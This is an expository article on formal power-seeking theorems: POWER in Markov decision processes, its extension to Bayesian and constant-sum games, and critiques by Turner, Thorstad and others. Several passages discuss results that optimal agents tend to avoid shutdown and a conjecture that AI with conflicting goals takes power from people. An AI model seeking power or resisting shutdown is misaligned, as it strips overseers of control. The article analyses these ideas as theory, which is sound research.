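# Power and power-seeking theorems in settings with several agents

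## What do the single-agent theorems say, and what does a game add?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which actions serve an agent best when its goal could be almost anything. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to do well by some measure, such as a person, a robot or a program that plays a video game. The theorems grew out of a conjecture about artificial intelligence that Steve Omohundro proposed in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". It holds that agents with very different final goals will find the same intermediate things useful, such as staying in operation and holding resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave the first formal theory of this idea. It defines a quantity called POWER, which measures how well an agent can do from a situation on average over many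 goals it might have. The capitals distinguish it from the everyday word.

The single-agent theorems assume that everything in the world besides the agent follows fixed rules. When there is a second agent, what the first can achieve depends on what the second chooses, so extending POWER to this case requires some game theory.

### One agent and its options

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting over time. It has finitely many states and actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of future rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts for 0.81. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and its value is the total discounted reward the agent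 can expect by following it. The optimal value V*(s,γ) is the highest value that any policy achieves from state s.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a small example in which an agent moves along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The agent collects a single reward of 1 on entering the right-hand cell. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy is always to move right. The optimal value V from the middle cell satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives 0.976. The value from the left-hand cell is 0.857, because the reward is one step further away.

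An optimal value belongs to one reward function, so it measures how well placed the agent is for one goal. POWER averages over many:

POWER(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s,γ) − R(s)]

The E stands for the average over reward functions R, drawn from a distribution the analyst chooses. For each R, V* is the best the agent could do from state s. The current state's reward, R(s), is subtracted because the agent collects it whatever it does next. Harris, who later ran experiments with POWER, explains that this gives the agent no credit for starting in a lucky state. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. An agent that receives 1 at every later step accumulates γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1−γ) and would otherwise grow without limit. Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ brings this back to 1, so POWER can be read as an average reward per future step, with nearer steps weighted more.

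Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. If the agent's next step must take it to one particular end state, where it stays for good, it receives that state's reward r at every later step. The formula then gives r, which averages 1/2. If the agent can choose between two end states, it takes the better one. The chance that both rewards fall below x is x², so the larger of the two averages 2/3. With three end states the average is 3/4, and with n it is n/(n+1). Each further option raises the average, but by less than the one before.

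An option also adds less to POWER if the agent cannot stay in the state it leads to. In one example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can stay in its present state or alternate between that state and a second one, where it cannot stay. Its POWER in the present state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ). For a very short-sighted agent this is close to 2/3, the value it would have if the agent could stay in either state. As γ approaches 1 it falls to 7/12, because an agent that prefers the second state can be there only every other step.

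The discount factor matters in larger environments too. Harris computed POWER for an agent moving through a grid maze. With a low γ, the agent had roughly the same POWER at every junction, less in the corridors and least at the dead ends. With a high γ, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the whole maze that were not very far from any other cell.

### What "most reward functions" means

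POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions, and an analyst can choose a distribution that gives any answer. If every reward function in the distribution gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. A claim that agents tend to keep their options open therefore has to hold, in some sense, across distributions.

Turner and colleagues get this by rearranging rewards. Imagine an agent at a fork. The left branch leads to one end state, A. The right branch leads to a further choice between two end states, B and C. The agent cares only about where it ends up. Take three reward values, say 1, 2 and 3, and hand them out to the end states in every possible way:

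| Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |

Four of the six orderings favour the right branch, and any other three distinct values would give the same count. The count doesn't depend on how likely each ordering is. The set of all rearrangements is called the orbit of the reward function. A statement such as "right is better than left" holds for most reward functions when, in every orbit, at least as many members favour right as favour left. "Most" is therefore weaker here than in ordinary use, because it includes an even split. The same definition applies to a distribution over reward functions, whose orbit is formed by rearranging which states get which rewards.

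Right can never lose this vote because each ordering that favours left can be paired with one that favours right. In an ordering that favours left, A has the top reward. Swapping the rewards of A and B gives B the top reward, which makes right better. In the table, the swap turns the fifth row into the second and the sixth into the fourth. Different left-favouring orderings always turn into different right-favouring ones, so at least as many orderings favour right as favour left. Here, two more favour right, the rows in which C has the top reward.

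The general theorem applies the same pairing to entire futures. A future is the record of how often the agent visits each state when it follows a given policy from a given starting state, with later visits discounted. One state's futures contain a copy of another's if swapping some states in pairs turns every future available from the second state into one available from the first. Futures that are never the single best for any reward function can be left out of the comparison. Turner and colleagues proved that when this condition holds, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward functions, at every discount factor. They also proved that if the futures that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, and the agent can reach the states in those futures only by taking one of the two actions, then the first action is optimal for most reward functions.

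Turner and colleagues concede that symmetry this exact is hard to find outside toy examples. Their main theorem therefore requires less symmetry, but it covers only agents that care solely about average reward over an unlimited future (the case γ = 1). The route such an agent takes doesn't affect its average reward, so the theorem compares only the states and loops where the agent can settle. If one set of these contains a copy of another, the agent will tend to end up in the first set, provided that neither set shares states with the remaining alternatives. It follows that if a model represents shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, and the agent could settle in other states instead, then most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. If the rules stay the same but the rewards are shuffled, avoiding the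 ghosts is still usually best, because a player who survives has thousands of possible futures instead of one.

Optimal agents do not always go where POWER is highest. The appendix to the paper has an environment where one move leads to POWER of 3/4 and another to POWER of 2/3, yet the first move is optimal with probability only 1/3 when rewards are uniformly distributed. The first move makes one more end state reachable, but it is a longer route to the others. Leading to high POWER and being optimal for most goals are therefore separate properties that need separate proofs.

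### How far the theorems reach

These theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Real systems rarely act optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have the reader buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say the reader therefore has the power to win. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to a wide class of suboptimal decision procedures, so the assumption of optimality is not the theorems' weakest point.

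The step from reward functions to goals is weaker. Turner's website now has a warning above Stavrianos's article on POWER for several agents, saying that it is a misconception to read reward functions as specifying an AI's goals. In training, reward is a signal that adjusts the system, and the resulting system need not be trying to get reward. In May 2023 Turner added a harsher note to the forum version of the single-agent work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". These objections don't affect the mathematics. But a reward function in these theorems is best read as a way of scoring outcomes, with an idealised agent assumed to maximise the score, and a count of reward functions does not estimate how trained AI systems will behave.

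Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether counting reward functions shows what an agent will do. An agent maximises the values it has, so if those values favour shutdown, it will shut down, even if most rearrangements of them would have favoured carrying on. In Thorstad's example, a large network of connected states replaces the single shutdown state. The agent can never leave the network once inside, and each state in it stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough to contain a copy of everything the agent could do outside, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Either adding harmless states can make an agent safe, or the number of states is a poor guide to what agents value.

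This looks right, but it does not refute the theorem. The conclusion depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, and anyone who applies it to a real system has to defend that division. Turner and colleagues had already allowed that designers may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others.

### What a game adds

Game theory starts from a simpler picture, without time. In a normal-form game each player chooses a strategy once, without seeing the others' choices, and the combination settles everyone's reward. That combination, one strategy for every player, is a strategy profile. A strategy may be mixed, which means that the player randomises. The stag hunt is a standard example, here with the rewards that Garrido-Merchán uses and the row player's reward first:

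| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against given strategies of the other players. The best response to a stag hunter is to hunt stag, which yields 4 rather than 3, and the best response to a hare hunter is to hunt hare, which yields 3 rather than 1. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare.

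An equilibrium can be worse for every player than another possible outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either choice, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1.

How far the players' interests agree is a matter of how their rewards relate:

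- In a constant-sum game the rewards add up to the same total whatever happens, as when two shops compete for the same hundred customers. When the total is zero the game is zero-sum. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails at random.
- In a common-payoff game all players always receive the same reward, like two people carrying a piano. Agreement about the goal does not guarantee the best result. Garrido-Merchán gives a game with three equilibria in pure strategies, worth 10, 6 and 4 to both players, where a mismatch can cost both of them 20. A player who faces a partner still trying things at random does best with the cautious action, and two such learners settle on 4.

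Most situations, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma among them, fall under neither heading.

Two richer kinds of game matter for POWER. In a Bayesian game, each player has a private type, drawn at the start from a distribution that everyone knows, and a player's reward can depend on the types as well as the actions. For example, an established firm may have to decide whether to fight a newcomer without knowing whether the newcomer is strong. A strategy gives an action for each type the player might have, and in equilibrium each action is a best response for its type. Since a type can be a goal, this is a natural model for players who might have any of many goals.

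A stochastic game reintroduces time. All players' actions together determine the next state, and each player has its own reward function. Two robots moving through a maze with corridors one robot wide are playing a stochastic game. With a single player, a stochastic game is exactly a Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán shows that a game with several players also reduces to a Markov decision process for one player if every other player follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state. Averaging over the other players' actions gives the probabilities of the next state, and the optimal policies of the resulting process are exactly the remaining player's best responses.

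POWER is easy to compute for one player among several once the other players' behavior is specified, a step the single-agent formula doesn't need. Stavrianos gives the example of a team project in which each member has some goal for the finished work. If the teammates carry out a member's every instruction, that member can do as well as the project allows. If they sabotage every step, the same member, with the same abilities, can do very little. Usually the teammates pursue their own goals, which raises the question of how to define a player's options when they depend on what others do.

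## Why is an agent's power hard to define when others act too?

In a game, "the best an agent can do" can mean several things, and two players with two actions each are enough to show the difference. Row chooses A or B while Column chooses L or R, and neither sees the other's choice first. Row's reward comes first in each cell:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
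| Row plays B | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

### Four readings of "the best Row can do"

If Column does whatever suits Row, the answer is 4, because Row plays A and Column plays L. In effect, Row has chosen for both of them.

If Column acts to minimise Row's reward, the answer is the highest expected reward Row can guarantee. Row gets at least 0 from A and at least 1 from B, so it can guarantee only 1 with a single action. It can guarantee more by randomising. Suppose Row plays A with probability p. Its expected reward is 4p + (1−p) = 1 + 3p against L, and 2(1−p) = 2 − 2p against R. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the guarantee is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/5. Row then expects 1.6 whatever Column does. Column's own rewards don't affect this calculation.

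A third reading takes Column's strategy as given and asks for Row's best response. If Column plays L with probability q, A is worth 4q and B is worth q + 2(1−q) = 2 − q, and Row takes the larger:

| Column's strategy | Value of A | Value of B | Row's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| always L (q = 1) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| a coin toss (q = 1/2) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| L two times in five (q = 2/5) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
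| always R (q = 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Every figure from 1.6 to 4 is correct for some value of q. The lowest equals Row's guarantee because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The theorem states that when two players can randomise, the highest payoff one can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the other can limit them. Full sabotage and full help are therefore the two ends of the range, as Stavrianos describes them.

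The fourth reading assumes that the players are in a Nash equilibrium, and this game has three. In one, Row plays A, Column plays L, and Row gets 4. In another, they play B and R, and Row gets 2. In the third, both randomise. Column expects p from L and 1−p from R, so Column is willing to mix only if p = 1/2, and Row is willing to mix only if q = 2/5. Row then gets 1.6. This is the same amount that Row can guarantee, but the half-and-half mix doesn't guarantee it, because Row would get only 1 if Column switched to R. Column's interests don't show which equilibrium to expect, because Column gets 1 in both of the equilibria without randomising.

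### Averaging over goals

These figures are all for one goal, but POWER averages over many. Suppose the rewards of the four outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as in the single-agent examples. With Column's full help, Row gets the best of four outcomes, which averages 4/5. If Column always plays L, Row gets the better of two, which averages 2/3. If Column tosses a coin, each of Row's actions is worth the mean of two rewards. These means tend to differ less than single rewards, so Row gains less by choosing between them, and the average is 37/60, or about 0.62.

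Row's guarantee averages exactly 1/2. Swapping the table's rows and columns and replacing every reward r with 1 − r swaps the players' roles, so a guarantee of v becomes 1 − v. The new table is just as likely as the old one, so the average must equal one minus itself. An agent with a single possible outcome also averages 1/2, so against an opponent who knows the goal and opposes it, Row's choice of action only offsets Column's on average.

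It also matters whether Column knows Row's goal. Say Row is equally likely to have the rewards in the first table or the same rewards with the columns swapped, so that AR is worth 4, AL 0, BL 2 and BR 1. Row's average is then:

| | Column knows Row's goal | Column does not |
|---|---|---|
| Column helps | 4 | 3 |
| Column does its worst | 1.6 | 2 |

A helper who doesn't know the goal will pick the wrong column half the time, leaving Row with 2 instead of 4. Similarly, an enemy who doesn't know the goal is less dangerous than one who does, because Row can always play A, which yields 4 under one goal and 0 under the other whichever column the enemy picks.

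Averaging doesn't solve the problem with equilibria, and in this example makes it worse. Suppose Column's rewards are unchanged and Column doesn't know Row's goal. If Column plays L with any probability q of at least 3/5, Row's best response is A under the first goal and B under the second. Column then faces A half the time, expects 1/2 from either action, and has no reason to change q. Each such q gives an equilibrium, so Row's average reward, (1 + 5q)/2, can be anything from 2 to 3.

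### Choosing a reading

Stavrianos and Turner posted the forum version of Stavrianos's article, *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), under the user names midco and TurnTrout. In the comments, Turner recalls first thinking of power in worst-case terms, as the ability to enforce one's will "against the best efforts of the other players", and then deciding that this "wasn't quite right". Turner doesn't say why, but the game above suggests a reason. Row's guarantee is 1.6 whether Column helps Row, opposes Row or chooses by coin flip. Turner wanted to understand how players affect one another, and the guarantee doesn't change with how Column behaves.

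Turner based the replacement definition on an analogy between an agent's current state in a Markov decision process and the other players' strategies in a one-shot game, reasoning that each is the situation the agent faces. POWER then becomes the player's average payoff, over its possible goals, from the best response to a given strategy profile. Stavrianos writes this out for Bayesian games, where the other players have goals of their own.

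Adam Shimi, a researcher who commented on the article, pointed out a drawback of the new definition. Unlike the worst-case reading, it requires someone to find out what the other players will actually do, which Shimi called ["a whole new complex problem of inferring strategies"]. Shimi then partly withdrew the point because the article ties POWER to Nash equilibria, which are at least well studied. That concession seems too generous, since equilibrium only narrows Row's figure to 4, 2 or 1.6, and someone still has to work out which value applies.

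Neither Stavrianos nor Turner answered this objection directly, but their stated aims supply a better reply. Turner wanted to know how one player's gain in power can make others lose it, and Stavrianos hoped to express this effect as a function of how similar the players' rewards are. Their result for players with opposed goals covers every strategy profile, so it doesn't require a forecast of which one will occur. Calculating the POWER of a particular person in a particular situation does require that forecast, which has to come from elsewhere.

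Harris, who needed actual numbers for experiments with two agents, looked at the equilibrium reading and rejected it. The obvious extension of single-agent POWER would use each agent's value at a Nash equilibrium, and since there may be several equilibria, POWER would have no definite value. (Harris trains the agents in turn and freezes the first one's policies.)

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid the same obstacle by combining the readings. They want an AI to calculate how many goals a person could attain. The AI models each person as having fixed beliefs about what other people will do, and as expecting the worst from the AI itself, within whatever limits the AI has committed to. This settles how people behave before the AI chooses its own policy, so there is no equilibrium to select. The AI then works out what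 each person would achieve under the policy it actually follows, which need not be the worst one. Heitzig and Potham chose the pessimistic assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, and don't defend it as realistic. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they take a model of human behaviour as given, and note that people in it do not best-respond to the AI's policy, which they cannot observe. Whoever builds the model of human behaviour still has to solve Shimi's problem of inferring strategies.

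### Power as what a player can force

Game theorists and logicians have an older account of power that doesn't require predicting what other players will do. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced it in 1982 to study voting in committees. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) calls a coalition, which may be a single player, effective for a set of outcomes if it "can guarantee the outcome of the game" will lie in that set. Row is effective for the set {AL, AR}, by playing A, and for {BL, BR}, by playing B. Row can't force AL alone, but Row and Column together can force any outcome. Once Row has a goal, this account agrees with the worst-case reading for players who don't randomise. The worst outcome is worth 0 in one of Row's sets and 1 in the other, so Row can guarantee 1.

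The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates effectivity with the Council of the European Economic Community under the Treaty of Rome. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes. No country could force a result alone, but France, Germany and Italy together could force any result. Luxembourg's vote never decided whether a coalition reached 12, because the other countries' votes always added up to an even number and so never to 11. For acts that the Commission had not proposed, the 12 votes had to come from at least four countries, so Luxembourg could matter as the fourth.

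Stavrianos defines POWER for one player at a time, so it can't measure what France, Germany and Italy can do jointly. Effectivity, on the other hand, doesn't distinguish France alone from Luxembourg alone, because it assigns no power to either. Yet if Germany and Italy vote for a Commission proposal and Belgium and the Netherlands vote against it, France's vote decides the outcome and Luxembourg's doesn't. A measure that takes the other votes as given captures this difference.

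Effectivity also doesn't capture the advantage of being able to respond to what others do. In *A New Game Equivalence, its Logic and Algebra*, Van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist compare two games, here played by Ann and Ed, with outcomes p, q and r. In one game, Ann either ends play at p or lets Ed choose between q and r. In the other, Ed moves first and decides whether Ann will choose between p and q or between p and r. In both games, Ann can force p and can also force "q or r", and Ed's powers match too. The games are therefore the same in terms of effectivity, and for any goal Ann can guarantee the same result in each.

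But suppose Ed chooses by tossing a coin, and Ann's rewards are drawn uniformly as before. When Ed moves first, Ann always picks the better of two known outcomes and averages 2/3. In the other game, she has to choose between p and a gamble on q or r, and averages 31/48, or about 0.65. Van Benthem and colleagues do distinguish the two games, using a finer notion called a basic power, which is the exact set of outcomes that can still occur when a player follows some strategy. Ann has the basic power {p, q} only when Ed moves first, because only then can she limit the result to those two outcomes and leave the choice between them to Ed. The researchers' analysis leaves out preferences and types, as they acknowledge, so it doesn't measure how much better off Ann is.

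Recent work on AI has returned to the worst-case reading. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an AI adviser's suggestions some fraction ε of the time and otherwise acts alone. The person's power is what they can still guarantee whatever the adviser says. In Oberman's smallest example, the right action is worth 1 per round, and an adviser who always recommends what the person would have done anyway does not reduce their reward. But their guarantee falls to 1 − ε, because they could not resist if the adviser turned against them. Oberman draws on the republican idea of freedom, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit, that being at someone's mercy is a loss of freedom even if that person is kind. Under a fixed-profile reading, the person loses no power as long as the adviser stays kind. Oberman's reading seems better for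 judging whether a person is safe from an adviser whose intentions are unknown, but it is a poor guide to how well the person will actually do.

Oberman also objects to POWER's averaging. Averaging requires a distribution over goals, which critics regard as the weak point of the power-seeking theorems. POWER also reflects luck as well as control, since even an agent with no choices has some POWER. Oberman instead keeps a separate guarantee for every possible goal, and counts one position as more powerful than another only if it is at least as good for all of them. Many pairs then have no ranking. For example, a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel are each better placed than the other for some goals. Ranking them requires deciding how much each goal counts, which POWER's distribution specifies.

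## Is power zero-sum when goals are opposed?

Stavrianos and Turner became interested in how one player's gain in power becomes another's loss through Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture. The conjecture holds that an AI whose goals conflict with people's will tend to cause a catastrophe, because gaining power for its own ends means taking power from them. It drew on the intuition, which nobody had yet formalized mathematically, that agents fight over resources once they are advanced enough.

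In a constant-sum game, one side's gain in reward is always the other side's loss. Stavrianos proved that the players' POWERs in such a game add up to at least the constant, and to exactly the constant only in a Nash equilibrium. Total POWER is therefore fixed only when everyone plays well, and is larger when players play badly.

### Goals as types

The setting is a Bayesian game, in which each player i has a private, randomly drawn type tᵢ that represents i's goal. One player's type may carry information about another's. Each player i chooses an action aᵢ at the same time as the others and receives the reward rᵢ(tᵢ, a), where a is the list of all players' actions. This reward does not depend on the other players' types. Player i's strategy is σᵢ, the profile of all strategies is σ, and σ₋ᵢ is the profile of every strategy except i's.

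A player who knows their own type can calculate what each action is worth on average. Game theorists call this the interim expected utility:

fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) = E[rᵢ(tᵢ, a)]

The average covers the types the others may have, given i's own type, and any randomness in how they act. POWER is then

POWER(i, σ) = E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

where the maximum is over i's actions and the average is over i's types. The discount factor and the subtracted reward of the single-agent formula drop out, because the game lasts one move.

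Suppose two players, Row and Column, play matching pennies with stakes of 1, and a coin toss decides which of them wants the coins to match. Column shows heads with probability 0.9 when Column wants a match and 0.3 when Column wants a mismatch. If Row wants a mismatch, Row can infer that Column wants a match and will probably show heads, so Row's best choice is tails, which is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If Row wants a match, Column shows heads with probability 0.3, so tails is again best and is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Row's POWER is the average of these two values, 0.6.

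### The theorem and its proof

Let the rewards add up to c for every combination of types and actions. Stavrianos's proof takes five lines:

1. Σ POWER(i, σ) = Σ E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]. This is the definition, added up over the players.
2. ≥ Σ E[fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)], with aᵢ now chosen as σᵢ prescribes. The best action is worth at least as much as the average of the actions the player really takes.
3. = Σ E[rᵢ(tᵢ, a)]. Since fᵢ is already an average over the other players' types and actions, averaging it over i's own type and action gives i's expected reward in the game as played.
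4. = E[Σ rᵢ(tᵢ, a)]. A sum of averages is the average of the sum.
5. = c, because the rewards add up to c every time.

Only the second line can create a gap. A player contributes nothing to the gap if every action they might take is a best response for their type, and a positive amount otherwise. These contributions cannot cancel out, so the total equals c exactly when everybody is playing a best response, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in a Bayesian game.

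The first four lines hold in every game, so total POWER is always at least the total expected reward, and the two are equal exactly when the players are at equilibrium. Only the last line relies on the game being constant-sum, which means that the total expected reward is the same however the players play.

Stavrianos illustrates the result with chess, scoring a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as a win for Black, so the two players' rewards add up to 0. Two beginners can't both win, but an optimal strategy would easily beat either of them, so each has a POWER close to 1 and the total is close to 2. Stavrianos describes this as double counting. When one player makes a mistake, the reward at stake counts towards that player's POWER, because they could have avoided the mistake, and towards the opponent's, because the opponent can exploit it.

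### Matching pennies

In ordinary matching pennies each player has only one goal, so calculating POWER requires no averaging over goals. Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent shows heads with probability q. Heads is worth q − (1−q) = 2q − 1 to the matcher, and tails is worth 1 − 2q. The matcher's POWER is the larger of the two, |2q−1|. Similarly, the opponent's POWER is |2p−1|.

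| p | q | Matcher's POWER | Opponent's POWER | Total POWER | Matcher's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first row is the only equilibrium, and the total there is 0, as the theorem requires. In the last row both players always show heads. The matcher wins every time, but the opponent could win every time by switching to tails, so both have a POWER of 1.

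Each player's POWER in this game depends only on how predictable the other player is. POWER measures how well a player could do with the best available action, whether or not the player could find that action. In the second row, the matcher therefore has a POWER of 0.8 even if it keeps tossing a fair coin because it doesn't know that the opponent favours heads.

### Better play does not always lower the total

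In research on game-playing programs, the amount by which total POWER exceeds c is called NashConv. It is the sum of what each player could gain in expected reward by switching alone to a best response. In a constant-sum game the players' expected rewards add up to c, so this sum equals total POWER minus c. In the third row above, the matcher could gain 0.16 by always showing heads and the opponent could gain 1.44 by always showing tails, so NashConv is 1.6. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) used NashConv to measure how far poker programs were from equilibrium.

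*OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library of games, gives the two-player version. It subtracts the constant from the sum of the two best-response payoffs, then halves the result to get a figure per player. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, make the same rearrangement for any number of players. Cai, Candogan and colleagues, in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, had already proved the inequality for networks of players in which each plays a two-player game with every neighbour. They find equilibria by minimising the sum of best-response payoffs, which is the same as total POWER. Stavrianos's contribution is therefore to link an existing inequality to POWER and to goals that vary.

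This link also provides a way to check a claim that Stavrianos drew from the theorem: as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them, POWER becomes scarcer. In a comment Stavrianos explained that improving your actions leaves your own POWER unchanged but lowers your opponents'. The first half is right, because POWER(i, σ) doesn't depend on i's own strategy. Matching pennies refutes the second half. Start from the second row of the table and let the players take turns to switch to a best response:

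| Move | p | q | Matcher's POWER | Opponent's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| matcher switches to heads | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| opponent switches to tails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| matcher switches to tails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The matcher's first move raises its expected reward from 0 to 0.8. It also makes the matcher predictable, which raises the opponent's POWER from the lowest possible value to the highest. The players can continue like this forever, each improving its expected reward whenever it can, and their total POWER stays at 2.

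A weaker version of Stavrianos's claim is true, in which power becomes scarce as play approaches equilibrium. This is a narrower condition than each player getting better at beating the others. Martin and Sandholm prove that NashConv is a convex function of the players' strategies in two-player constant-sum games with finitely many actions, so if both players move the same fraction of the way towards an equilibrium, the excess shrinks by at least that fraction. Moving halfway from the last row of the first table to the first row cuts the total from 2 to 1.

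Real learning programs show the same difference. Lanctot and colleagues trained programs on Leduc poker, a small game with six cards and two rounds of betting. Their methods did better against a set of fixed opponents than an earlier method, neural fictitious self-play, but the earlier method ended up closer to equilibrium. Because poker is zero-sum, total POWER was higher with the programs that were better at beating those opponents.

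With three or more players, steady learning may not reduce total POWER. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, notes that two standard learning methods are guaranteed to reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games but not in games with more players. Ganzfried ran both for 20,000 rounds on a three-player poker game with five cards. One of them, counterfactual regret minimization, did extremely well for several hundred rounds and then got significantly worse. Ganzfried's own method, designed to reduce NashConv directly, lowered the most that any single player could gain to 0.0016. Total POWER was therefore at most three times that, or 0.0048, which is close to the theorem's minimum.

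### When POWER changes hands

Under the theorem, the players' POWERs in a constant-sum game add up to at least c, but all of them can have a lot of POWER at once. Total POWER is bounded from above only in equilibrium, although the word "scarcity" suggests a general upper bound.

With two players, both have their lowest possible POWER at equilibrium. A player's best response to any strategy does at least as well as the amount that player can guarantee, so their POWER is never below that guarantee. By the minimax theorem, the two guarantees add up to c. The two POWERs also add up to c at equilibrium, so each player's POWER must equal their guarantee. Every equilibrium therefore divides the total in the same way, and POWER can pass from one player to the other only if somebody is playing imperfectly.

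When the game itself changes and both players play as well as they can, one player's gain in POWER is exactly the other's loss. Suppose the matcher puts up a mirror that shows the opponent's coin before the matcher chooses. The matcher now always wins, so the matcher's POWER rises from 0 to 1, the opponent's falls from 0 to −1, and the total is still 0. This follows from applying the theorem before and after the change, and it is much closer to a fight over resources than anything that happens inside a single game. But the opponent's loss depends on how the matcher plays. If the matcher ignores the mirror and always shows heads, the opponent has a POWER of 1 even with the mirror there.

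With three players, POWER can shift from one player to another between equilibria of the same game. Cai and colleagues give an example with players a, b and c, where a can only show heads. Player a wins 1 from b if their coins match and pays b 1 if they differ. Player b likewise wins 1 from c if their coins match and pays c 1 if they differ. If b shows tails and c shows heads, no player can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, and the rewards of a, b and c are −1, 0 and 1. If b tosses a fair coin instead, this is still an equilibrium, but all three have an expected reward of 0. POWER equals expected reward at an equilibrium, so b's change moves one unit of POWER from c to a. Player b has a POWER of 0 in both cases and so has no reason to prefer either equilibrium.

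### How opposed the goals have to be

POWER is appealing because it averages over many goals. Neither Stavrianos nor Turner discusses how much goals can vary in a constant-sum game, but the answer takes only a few lines to derive.

Suppose the players' types are independent, so that any type of one player can occur alongside any types of the others. Compare two possible types of player i, say t and t′, while everybody else's types and all the actions stay the same. The rewards add up to c in both cases. The other players' rewards haven't changed, because each depends only on its owner's type and on the actions. Player i's reward can't have changed either, so

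rᵢ(t, a) = rᵢ(t′, a)

for every list of actions a. Each player then has the same reward function whatever their type, and the average over goals is an average over one goal.

To get real variety in the goals, the types have to be linked so that the goals always oppose one another. With two players, Column's reward is c minus Row's, so a player who knows their own goal also knows the other's. The game is then a lottery over ordinary constant-sum games in which both players learn which one they are playing, as in the example where a coin toss decided who wanted the match. Column therefore can't be unsure what Row wants. With three players, each can be unsure what the others want, because one player's goal settles only what the other two get between them.

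Suppose the players' goals in that example are no longer linked, so each player wants a match or a mismatch with equal probability, independently of the other. Half the time they want the same thing, and their rewards add up to 2 or −2. Suppose also that Column shows heads with some probability q of at least 1/2, whatever Column's goal. Row's best response is to show heads when Row wants a match and tails when Row wants a mismatch, so Row shows heads half the time overall. Column then expects 0 from either side of the coin and has no reason to change. Every such q gives an equilibrium in which Row's POWER is 2q − 1 and Column's is 0. The total can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and Column can give Row more POWER without reducing its own.

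The restriction would disappear if a player's reward could also depend on the other players' types. In poker, for example, the cards are random and what a hand wins depends on everyone's cards, but the players' total reward is fixed. The proof still works in that case. But a card is a fact about the world that a player knows, and varying it is not the same as varying what the player wants.

This limits what the theorem implies about AI. An AI whose goal comes from a wide range of possible goals, regardless of what people want, is not playing a constant-sum game with them. Stavrianos hoped that a more general result would show that an AI with goals roughly unrelated to human ones has a reason to compete with people for POWER. The constant-sum theorem can't show this, because it assumes the conflict that such a result would have to derive.

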